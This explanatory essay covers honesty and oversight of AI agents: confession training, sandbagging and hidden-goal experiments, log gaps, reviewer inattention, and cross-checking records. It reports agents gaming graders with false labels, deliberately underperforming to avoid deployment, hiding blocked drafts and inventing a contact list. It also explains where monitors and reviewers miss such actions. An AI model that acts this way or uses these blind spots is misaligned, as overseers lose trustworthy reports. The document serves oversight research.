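A contractor can also lie about bad luck. Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, consider projects that suffer an unpredictable number of setbacks, such as bad ground on a building site or software packages that turn out to be incompatible. The sponsor sees whether the finished product works but not what happened during the project.

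A contractor who has been idle can cover up the delay by inventing a setback or by reporting a real one late. For example, a contractor who discovers a problem on Monday could do nothing until Friday and then report it as new, so that the problem seems to have taken up the whole week.

The best contract again has a soft deadline and a bonus for early delivery. In a 2021 draft, Feng and colleagues made the final payment rise in proportion to the time left on the schedule, so a contractor who stays idle and blames a setback loses part of the payment each day. If a setback occurs late, there may be too little time left to motivate the contractor. The sponsor then chooses at random between cancelling the project and granting the shortest extension that makes it workable. Because this can happen repeatedly, a project can run far over its schedule and budget and still be cancelled.

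A sponsor may find it hard to carry out a random cancellation when the project still looks worth finishing. According to a 2022 draft by Feng and colleagues, a sponsor who can't commit to randomising gives the contractor more time instead. The commitment could be easier to keep when the contractor is an AI agent, because the software running the agent can draw a random number and end the run without anyone reconsidering.

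Setbacks are often easier to check than progress. If a coding agent blames a broken package for a delay, the harness log may show whether the installation failed and when. A reviewer could then tell if the agent invented the setback or waited to report it.

### Confessions

In both contracts, the same reward has to motivate both the work and honest reporting about it. Training creates a similar conflict for an AI agent when graders score its final message as part of the answer, because admitting a fault may lower the score. Agents that misbehave seem to report less. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about 51% of reports by agents that had cheated mentioned the faulty test in their task, compared with about 83% of those by agents that had not cheated.

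OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a method that gives the report a reward of its own. After the model has answered, a system message asks for a *confession* with three parts:

- every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed
- an analysis of whether the answer followed each one
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

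A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it. The reward model can score a confession without being given the truth in advance, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of building special tests of honesty.

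OpenAI applied the method to a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of its leading models, using relatively little computation and data. Confession training made up a quarter of the total training and used different examples from those used to improve the answers, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't easily count words, so it labels each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" whether or not the number is right. These labels could fool a careless grader, but in its confession the model describes them and marks the instruction as not followed.

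### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI tested the model on tasks that differed from those used in training and were designed to provoke cheating, hallucination (stating invented facts), disobedience and scheming. Averaged across these tests, the model misbehaved and failed to confess 4.4% of the time.

The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it is not the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 4.4/20, or 22%, of its misbehaviour; at 60%, the figure would be about 7%. A principal who wants to know how far to trust a confession that reports no misbehaviour needs the rate among cases of misbehaviour.

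*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives some of these rates. In 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. The summary breaks down the results of five tests of hallucination:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

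The model hallucinated in 42.1% of these cases, including 2.9% where it did not confess, so it failed to confess about 7% of its hallucinations. However, the four shares add up to only 95.3%. If the remaining 4.7% were all unconfessed hallucinations, the figure would be about 16%.

False confessions may be more of a nuisance. The model confessed to hallucinating in about a fifth of the cases where it hadn't. If it hallucinated in only 5% of ordinary answers and the test rates still held, only about one confession in five would be true. A principal could use such confessions to choose what to check, but not to reject work automatically.

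A detailed confession isn't necessarily more reliable than a vague one. The experiments in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) used models with implanted quirks and a control model with none. When questioned, the control model still confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals, whose details came largely from the wording of the question.

### What the training changed

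A model can write a confession on request without being trained to confess, so the benefit of training is how much it improves those confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026). A separate model sorted the confessions by whether they blamed a specific failure on the bad behaviour, mentioned the behaviour elsewhere, expressed uncertainty about it, ignored it or denied it.

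Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, since most of its confessions were already correct. When it had misbehaved, training made it significantly more likely to name the failure in its confession and less likely to say only that it was unsure.

This doesn't show that the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions among the untrained model's failures either. The tests gave the model a reason to misbehave in its answer but not necessarily to lie about it afterwards. The trained model may just have looked harder for faults, which would still be useful to a principal. To test honesty, researchers would need a setting where the untrained model lies when asked to confess.

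Results also varied between tests, and apparently got worse on one test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. In that test, the model learned that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues read the failed confessions and found that most were borderline because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay below the threshold. A principal would probably care more about that reason than about the wrong answers.

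### Confessions and written reasoning

Confessions and chains of thought can reveal different things. A chain of thought has no fixed format, so it may include a problem that nobody thought to ask about. In a confession, the model answers set questions, and Barak and colleagues warn that it might do so honestly without raising anything else. But confessions still worked when the model had answered without writing any reasoning, so they may remain useful if future models reason less in words.

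Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor, using the tests from OpenAI's earlier study of monitorability. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in some cases the confession improved its score. Many of these tests check whether a hint or bias influenced the answer, which isn't quite what a confession is for. Barak and colleagues think tests of cheating would make a fairer comparison.

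They also suggest that a confessing model may have an advantage over an outside monitor because it has access to the internal activity that produced its answer. They had not yet tested whether models report more accurately on their own work than on another model's.

### Is it easier to confess than to deny?

A model that can fool the judge of its answers might also fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues reply that confessing is the path of least resistance. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. The trick earns more. When the model then has to confess, denying the trick might again succeed half the time. But the model can show exactly what it did, and the judge has to verify only that one thing. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, honesty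 earns more:

P(judge accepts an honest confession) > P(judge accepts a denial).

In one experiment, OpenAI used the same weak judge to grade both answers and confessions on the task with alternating sentence lengths. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to fool it with false labels, and the judge became worse at detecting wrong answers. But the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This supports the premise for cases where the trick is easy to describe and the judge can confirm the fault once it is pointed out.

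The premise is much weaker when the judge can't recognise the fault unaided. To verify the claim "nothing was wrong", a judge may have to check the entire work, which is as hard as grading it in the first place. Suppose a model has subtly tampered with a measurement, and the judge would notice only 1% of the time but would misunderstand an honest confession 5% of the time. The judge then accepts a denial 99% of the time and a confession 95% of the time, so training favours the denial. Arbital's cat pictures are hard to check for the same reason.

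Denying a fault is riskier for a model that is poor at predicting what the judge will notice, so the argument for confession is stronger for such models. OpenAI's researchers have said they are exploring heavy penalties for omissions and judges that use more computation than the model they judge. A developer could also plant faults and reward the model for reporting them, but a capable model might recognise the planted faults and confess only to those.

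Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a closely related choice. They trained small models to judge whether a program was correct. The answer "correct" always earned a reward *b*, because in the experiment nobody checked it. The answer "buggy" earned *r*, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. If a model's attempts to find such an input succeed with probability *p*, then honesty about buggy programs should survive training when

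*p* × *r* / *b* > 1.

One of their coding models started with *p* = 0.735, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*. They tested the rule in seven settings, including coding, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Honesty did not end up collapsed in any run above the threshold, though runs just above it could first dip towards bluffing. Honesty also survived in some runs slightly below the threshold, because the models got better at finding proof before bluffing took over. In one of the logic settings, a probe trained beforehand could still read the truth from a model's internal activity after its honesty had collapsed, so the model had not simply lost the ability to tell what was true.

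A developer can't solve the problem just by increasing the reward for admissions. When *p* × *r* / *b* reached 3, the two coding models labelled about half of the correct programs as buggy. At 2, they recognised correct programs about as often as before training. The models in these experiments were judging other people's programs, but rewarding a model for confessing to faults in its own work carries the same risk. The model learns to deny faults if the reward for admitting them is too small, and to confess to faults that don't exist if the reward is too large.

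### Faults the model does not recognise

OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. It calls the work a proof of concept whose accuracy is still imperfect, and notes that confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it.

Confusion may account for a large share of misbehaviour. The machine learning tasks in *BAITBENCH* (2026) contain optional shortcuts that raise an agent's score without solving the problem. Researchers examined what agents wrote in 681 runs where the agents submitted such a shortcut. The agents identified the shortcut or questioned their method in 59.3% of the runs, but in 42.7% they identified it and presented it as a successful strategy. An agent that considers the shortcut good work has no reason to confess it, although a list of the methods it used would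 still reveal it to the principal.

A small, independent reproduction of the confession experiment also suggests that recognising the fault is the main difficulty. It used Qwen3-8B and a similar task, which required alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model didn't learn to cheat by itself, so the researcher told it to write a word count after each sentence. It usually wrote the required number, whatever the sentence's real length. Over 100 training steps, its confessions became more honest while at most 10% of its paragraphs met the requirements.

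The researcher then added instructions that pressured the model, such as a warning that failed answers would count against it. The model remained honest under all of them except a direct order to claim full compliance, which reduced honest confessions to around 3%. In a separate test of models without confession training, most incorrect confessions came from a failure to check the work, and they largely disappeared when the prompt made the model number every word before confessing.

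The reproduction, however, shows only that a small model can learn to confess when the developer already knows the truth, which is a much easier case than the one OpenAI's method is meant for. A program counted the words and rewarded only true confessions, so the experiment doesn't test whether confessing is easier than fooling a judge.

### Training models to admit errors

A model may also learn to admit serious matters by practising on trivial ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted it when asked whether the answer was true, and in the other half it gave a correct answer and confirmed it.

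They then gave the model long tasks with a second objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, it had to book travel for a group of visitors while choosing only American Airlines flights, which were far more expensive. Afterwards, an interrogator asked whether it had hidden goals. The original model always denied it, for an F1 score of 0. The trained model admitted its hidden goals almost every time and rarely claimed to have one when it didn't, for a score of 0.98. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. Li and colleagues found that the model still made honest admissions when they gave it an innocent cover story.

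That is impressive for such simple training, but the result concerns hidden information more than hidden action. The objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat it. Li and colleagues note that the model reported the objective whether or not it had achieved it, and it succeeded in 45% to 100% of runs. Questions about harm also worked less well than questions about hidden goals. Another drawback is that the method deliberately trains the model to give some wrong answers.

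It is unclear whether a model needs a separate place to report honestly. Anthropic's researchers tried reserving part of the output for honest statements and found that it worked no better than training the model to be more honest in general. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates honest reporting from the model's main work more completely by putting it in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model does its main work, so training the adapter can't change that work. Confession training, by contrast, changes the same parameters that produce the answers.

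Adding a field for unresolved problems to an ordinary report is much less effective. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 artificial logs of an agent's work. In each log, the agent had sent a database query that never returned, and the user then asked a question that only this query could answer. The model had to answer the user and, in the same output, fill in a structured record with a section for anything unresolved.

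Only 29% of the records mentioned the missing result, and 71% stated that nothing remained open. Shorter records without such a section did worse, with only 5% mentioning it. A second run gave almost the same figures. In that run, the answers accompanying all 30 records that mentioned the problem also mentioned it, so readers learned nothing new about the missing data from the records. The model could have reported the problem. When Rocchia asked it directly whether any query had failed to return data, it answered yes for every log.

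The experiment doesn't show why the records did so much worse than confessions. Rocchia's model wasn't trained for the task, received no separate reward and wrote the record together with the answer instead of afterwards. Rocchia, who developed the record's format, recommends that software check any claim that nothing remains open. This check is simple here because a query with no result in the harness log disproves the claim.

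## How an agent can comply and an action still stay hidden

The principal can easily check for a missing query result because the harness log lists the query. But an agent can also meet every requirement and leave no visible gap for the principal to check. Suppose the account manager requires a plan, the final text of the email, a colleague's approval, a list of sent messages and a report. The manager receives all five, and everything in them is true, but none mentions the blocked draft because the manager never asked about refused attempts.

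This is *compliance without disclosure*, in which the agent delivers every required output but the principal cannot tell from those outputs that a consequential action occurred. An action is consequential here if knowing about it would have changed a decision, such as the colleague's approval of the second draft. Models may sometimes conceal actions deliberately, but a gap in the requirement hides an action whether or not the model meant to conceal it.

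### Errors, summaries and false reports

Other failures can look the same to the account manager, and it takes different evidence to identify each one.

| What happened | In the email case | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent reports the wrong recipient | The address book it consulted contained the same mistake |
| Ordinary summary | The report omits that the agent opened a style guide | The log shows the step, and knowing about it would have changed nothing |
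| False report | The agent reports that no check intervened | The harness log shows a refusal, and the agent received the message |
| Compliance without disclosure | The report correctly gives the recipient, the approval and the time | The outputs would look the same if the agent had written the final version at its first attempt |

An error is hard to tell from a deliberate falsehood, because a model can receive a message and lose track of it during a long run. A log can prove that an agent's report was false, but not that the agent meant to mislead.

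Whether an omission was ordinary summarising depends on what matters to the principal, and after a complaint almost any omission looks important. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends settling four things before anyone reads a record: the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. If the account manager has listed refused emails among the events to report, leaving one out is a breach. If not, the fault is in the requirement.

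### Five gaps in a requirement

Seen from the principal's side, there are five ways for a requirement to let an action through.

| Gap | In the email case | Change that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| The record doesn't cover the action | The manager gets the mail server's log, which the blocked draft never reached | Record every call the agent requests, including refused ones |
| The required field doesn't exist | The approval form has no place for earlier refusals | Add the field and have the harness fill it in |
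| The statement is true but too vague | "I revised the draft after a policy check" | Require both drafts and the rule that blocked the first |
| The pieces are spread over several agents | One agent receives the refusal and another asks for approval | Attach refusals to the task, so that they reach whoever approves it |
| The reader is overwhelmed | The refusal is entry 212 of 400 | Show refusals separately, before the approval button |

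Without the new field, it may be impossible to tell whether a rule about refusals was followed. The harness should fill in the field, because Rocchia's experiment showed that agents do so unreliably.

Vagueness is harder to spot than an empty field because the principal still gets an answer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives the example of a firm that claims "a person approves every external email". The tool settings do include an approval step, but they don't show whether anyone approved a particular email. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under a user's account, which doesn't establish that the user approved that recipient and attachment. A draft internet standard for agent identity states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The firm's policy therefore requires a *grant*, a specific permission that a separate server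 issues after a signed-in person approves it.

Even a grant of permission doesn't show what the person understood or whether they knew of an earlier refusal. Fixing one gap often leaves another, so the account manager probably needs more than one of the changes in the table.

### Records spread over several agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for Australia's industry department (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), explains why complete logs for each agent can still fail to show what the whole system did. Planning, decisions and messages are divided among the agents' separate contexts, so no single log contains the full chain of reasoning.

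Suppose three agents handle the email. The first reads the customer's record, the second writes the text, and the third submits it to the policy check and asks for approval. The third agent's log shows a refusal and then a success. The second agent's log shows a request to "make the tone more neutral" and a new draft. Someone who reads only one log sees nothing unusual. The reader has to put the entries from both logs in order to see that the second agent changed the tone because the policy check had refused the earlier draft.

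Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why an investigator may fail to trace an outcome to its cause:

- The record of the chain is incomplete or fragmented.
- The record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to identify.
- There was no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

Better record-keeping helps with the first two cases. In the last case, called diffuse causation, only the whole set of agents can be held responsible. For example, one agent might add the customer's town to an email, another the job title and a third the date of a complaint. Each detail is harmless alone, but together they identify the customer. No log contains an entry for disclosing the customer's identity, because no agent did it alone. To catch this, the principal has to check the finished email.

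Agents also lose information when they hand work to each other. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary that leaves out the departure airport and travel class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had been required to submit a form, the empty fields would have stopped the booking until someone asked the contractor.

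A form with a field for "previous refusals" would do the same for the email. The field should accept either a list or the word "none", because a blank could mean that there were no refusals or that nobody looked. Because forms cover only what their designer anticipated, Reid and colleagues also recommend a diagram of how information moved between agents and a log of what each agent inferred from the messages it received. Their report doesn't measure how much these proposals improve an investigation, but it suggests giving reviewers completed tasks and measuring how accurately and quickly they can reconstruct what happened.

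### What readers notice

A requirement that produces more entries than anyone can read has much the same effect as hiding some of them, though an entry that the principal receives but never reads isn't strictly hidden.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards they made spot checks by looking over the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of the changes. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of the work and passing tests as proof that the code was right. When they knew too little about a subject to judge the agent's work, they tended to trust it.

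Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers gave their agents small tasks, so not watching them was less risky. One developer did read and approve every line of code, because colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Still, the shortcuts matter when choosing which outputs to require, because someone who reads the plan instead of the log will miss every departure from the plan, and such departures are common.

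People also read less as a task goes on. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed four software engineers as they had an agent write a script for copying data between Excel files. All four concentrated while the agent was planning. Once it started working and text filled the screen, two looked away, and a third made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none of them knew how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did. Four people doing one task can't show how common this is, and a supervisor may not need to know the number of functions. But the engineers paid the most attention to the plan and little to the records of the work, where most hidden actions would appear. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another interview study, several software practitioners said that they skipped or gave up on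 reading the reasoning their agents displayed. One objected that following it closely turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

A better display might solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays its steps with summaries and screenshots.

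In the first study, participants asked the agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

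For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
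| Time taken when correctly finding an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. The new display helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and it made them surer of the wrong answers they accepted. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a real effect on accuracy.

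In a larger experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. In a third of the tasks, the code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they didn't fix, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

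Participants went beyond running the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could expose the fault. They recognised the fault in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more by other means. One program, for instance, ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again would not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

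A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Participants could read all of the code, so the experiment measures how well people check visible work, not whether a record discloses an action. Their checks failed far more often because they never produced the revealing evidence than because they misread it. This still suggests requiring that the account manager see the two drafts side by side, with the rule that blocked the first, which would help more than another hundred log entries.

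How much the principal learns from a log depends heavily on its reviewers. For example, if the log captures 95% of refusals and reviewers notice 40% of those, the principal learns of 38%. A perfect log would raise this only to 40%, while doubling the share that reviewers notice would raise it to 76%. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring that share by inserting known failures into the reviewers' normal workload.

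Principals also have to decide how often to check an agent's work. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, *Hedwig* (2026) found that 11 preferred to check in at key milestones, while two preferred to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Checking at milestones suits a reader with limited time, but a draft blocked between milestones will go unseen unless the harness alerts someone.

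### Comparing records with each other and with the world

A principal doesn't have to trust any single output. The agent, the harness, the approval system and the mail server keep separate records, so an action missing from one may appear in another. This is the strongest reply to the worry about hidden actions, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies it to a firm that claims a person approves every external email. The auditor has logs from the agent, the server that issues grants, and a mail gateway that every outgoing message must pass through.

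| Agent's log | Grant server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email with a named grant | Matching grant, issued before sending | Delivered, same recipient and attachment | The email complied |
| Email with only a confirmation in the chat window | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivered, same attachment | The email broke the policy |
| No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable, because people share the account |

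The agent's log was signed and passed every check for tampering, but it listed three emails and the gateway's log listed four. Looking up each gateway entry in the agent's log reveals messages that the agent's log omits, while looking up each of the agent's entries in the gateway's log reveals messages that were listed but never went out. Determining whether the agent was responsible for the fourth email requires another record, such as an identifier for the program that sent it.

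One email without a grant refutes the firm's claim. To support the claim, the auditor has to match every delivery to a grant and rule out any route around the gateway. Cross-checking is therefore much better at exposing a violation than at proving there were none.

The case is invented for teaching, so it doesn't show how often such comparisons succeed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28, so even a harness log sometimes needs to be checked against a separate record.

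The principal can also compare a report with the state of the world. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant believed the agent's log when it said that three items had been added to a shopping cart, though the cart contained only two. Checking the cart would have exposed this error, but it couldn't have revealed an item that the agent added and then removed. Similarly, the account manager's outbox shows what the agent sent but not what it tried to send.

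Cross-checking works when at least one record has a different author, the action leaves a trace in that record, and someone can match the entries. A shared task identifier makes matching much easier. If every record misses the same action, comparing them won't reveal it. For example, the outbox, the gateway log and the recipient's inbox all show the same final email, but none contains the blocked draft.

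Sources can also miss the same problem because one depends on another. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, the new display marked a requirement complete with a green tick whenever the agent's own trace did, even if the trace was wrong. The tick looked like a separate check, but it repeated the agent's claim.

Reid and colleagues describe a more elaborate case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked for the list, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file and named it as if it were an export of the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A record of who created the file, and from what source, would have shown that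 it came from the same mistake.

Agreement between two AI models is weaker evidence than it may seem. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often agreement misleads, which also depends on how often both models are wrong. But on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a log contains a violation, two models that are both wrong always agree. A second model is most useful if it can examine evidence that the first one didn't have.

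### When to restrict the agent instead

Asking for another output helps only if someone can act on it. If nobody would notice the action in time, the principal can instead have software prevent it. Suppose a harmful action occurs in a share *q* of runs and costs *H*. An output costs *r* per run to produce and read, and leads someone to stop the harmful action with probability *d*. If a restriction would block the action every time but cost *c* per run in lost work, it is the better choice when

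*c* < *r* + *q*(1 − *d*)*H*.

Suppose one email in a thousand would cause $50,000 of damage, reading a log costs $3 per run, and the reader stops 40% of harmful emails. A restriction is then worthwhile if it costs less than $33 per run. If the report arrives only after the email is sent, *d* is zero and the limit rises to $53. Forbidding the agent to write to customers at all would probably cost more than that. Making it stop after a refused draft would cost far less, because it affects only the runs with a refusal.

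*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring human decisions based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. But if the record omits refused emails, an agent that often rewrites them will seem as reliable as one that never does. The principal should fix the known gaps in the record before using it to expand an agent's permissions.

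Restrictions work best for rules that software can check. In the firm's case, the gateway could refuse any email without a matching grant instead of leaving the auditor to discover it later. Where agents delegate to each other, Reid and colleagues recommend giving each one only the permissions its task needs and rechecking those permissions at every sensitive action. A subagent that can't read customer records doesn't have to report that it left them alone, which is very useful for actions whose absence is hard to prove, such as copying data.

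But no gateway can reliably enforce a rule against revealing a customer's identity, because the details may be harmless until someone combines them. Reid and colleagues also note that tighter limits make agents less flexible, and agents are often valuable because they can handle cases nobody planned for. For such work, the principal still has to rely on records and whoever reads them.

The two approaches can support each other, since software that screens an agent's calls, like the Aegis program that Nian and colleagues tested, can also record them. In the email case, the harness could suspend the task after a refusal and resume it only once the approving colleague has both drafts and the rule that blocked the first. The agent could still propose new wording, but it couldn't get a second draft approved by someone who hadn't received the first.
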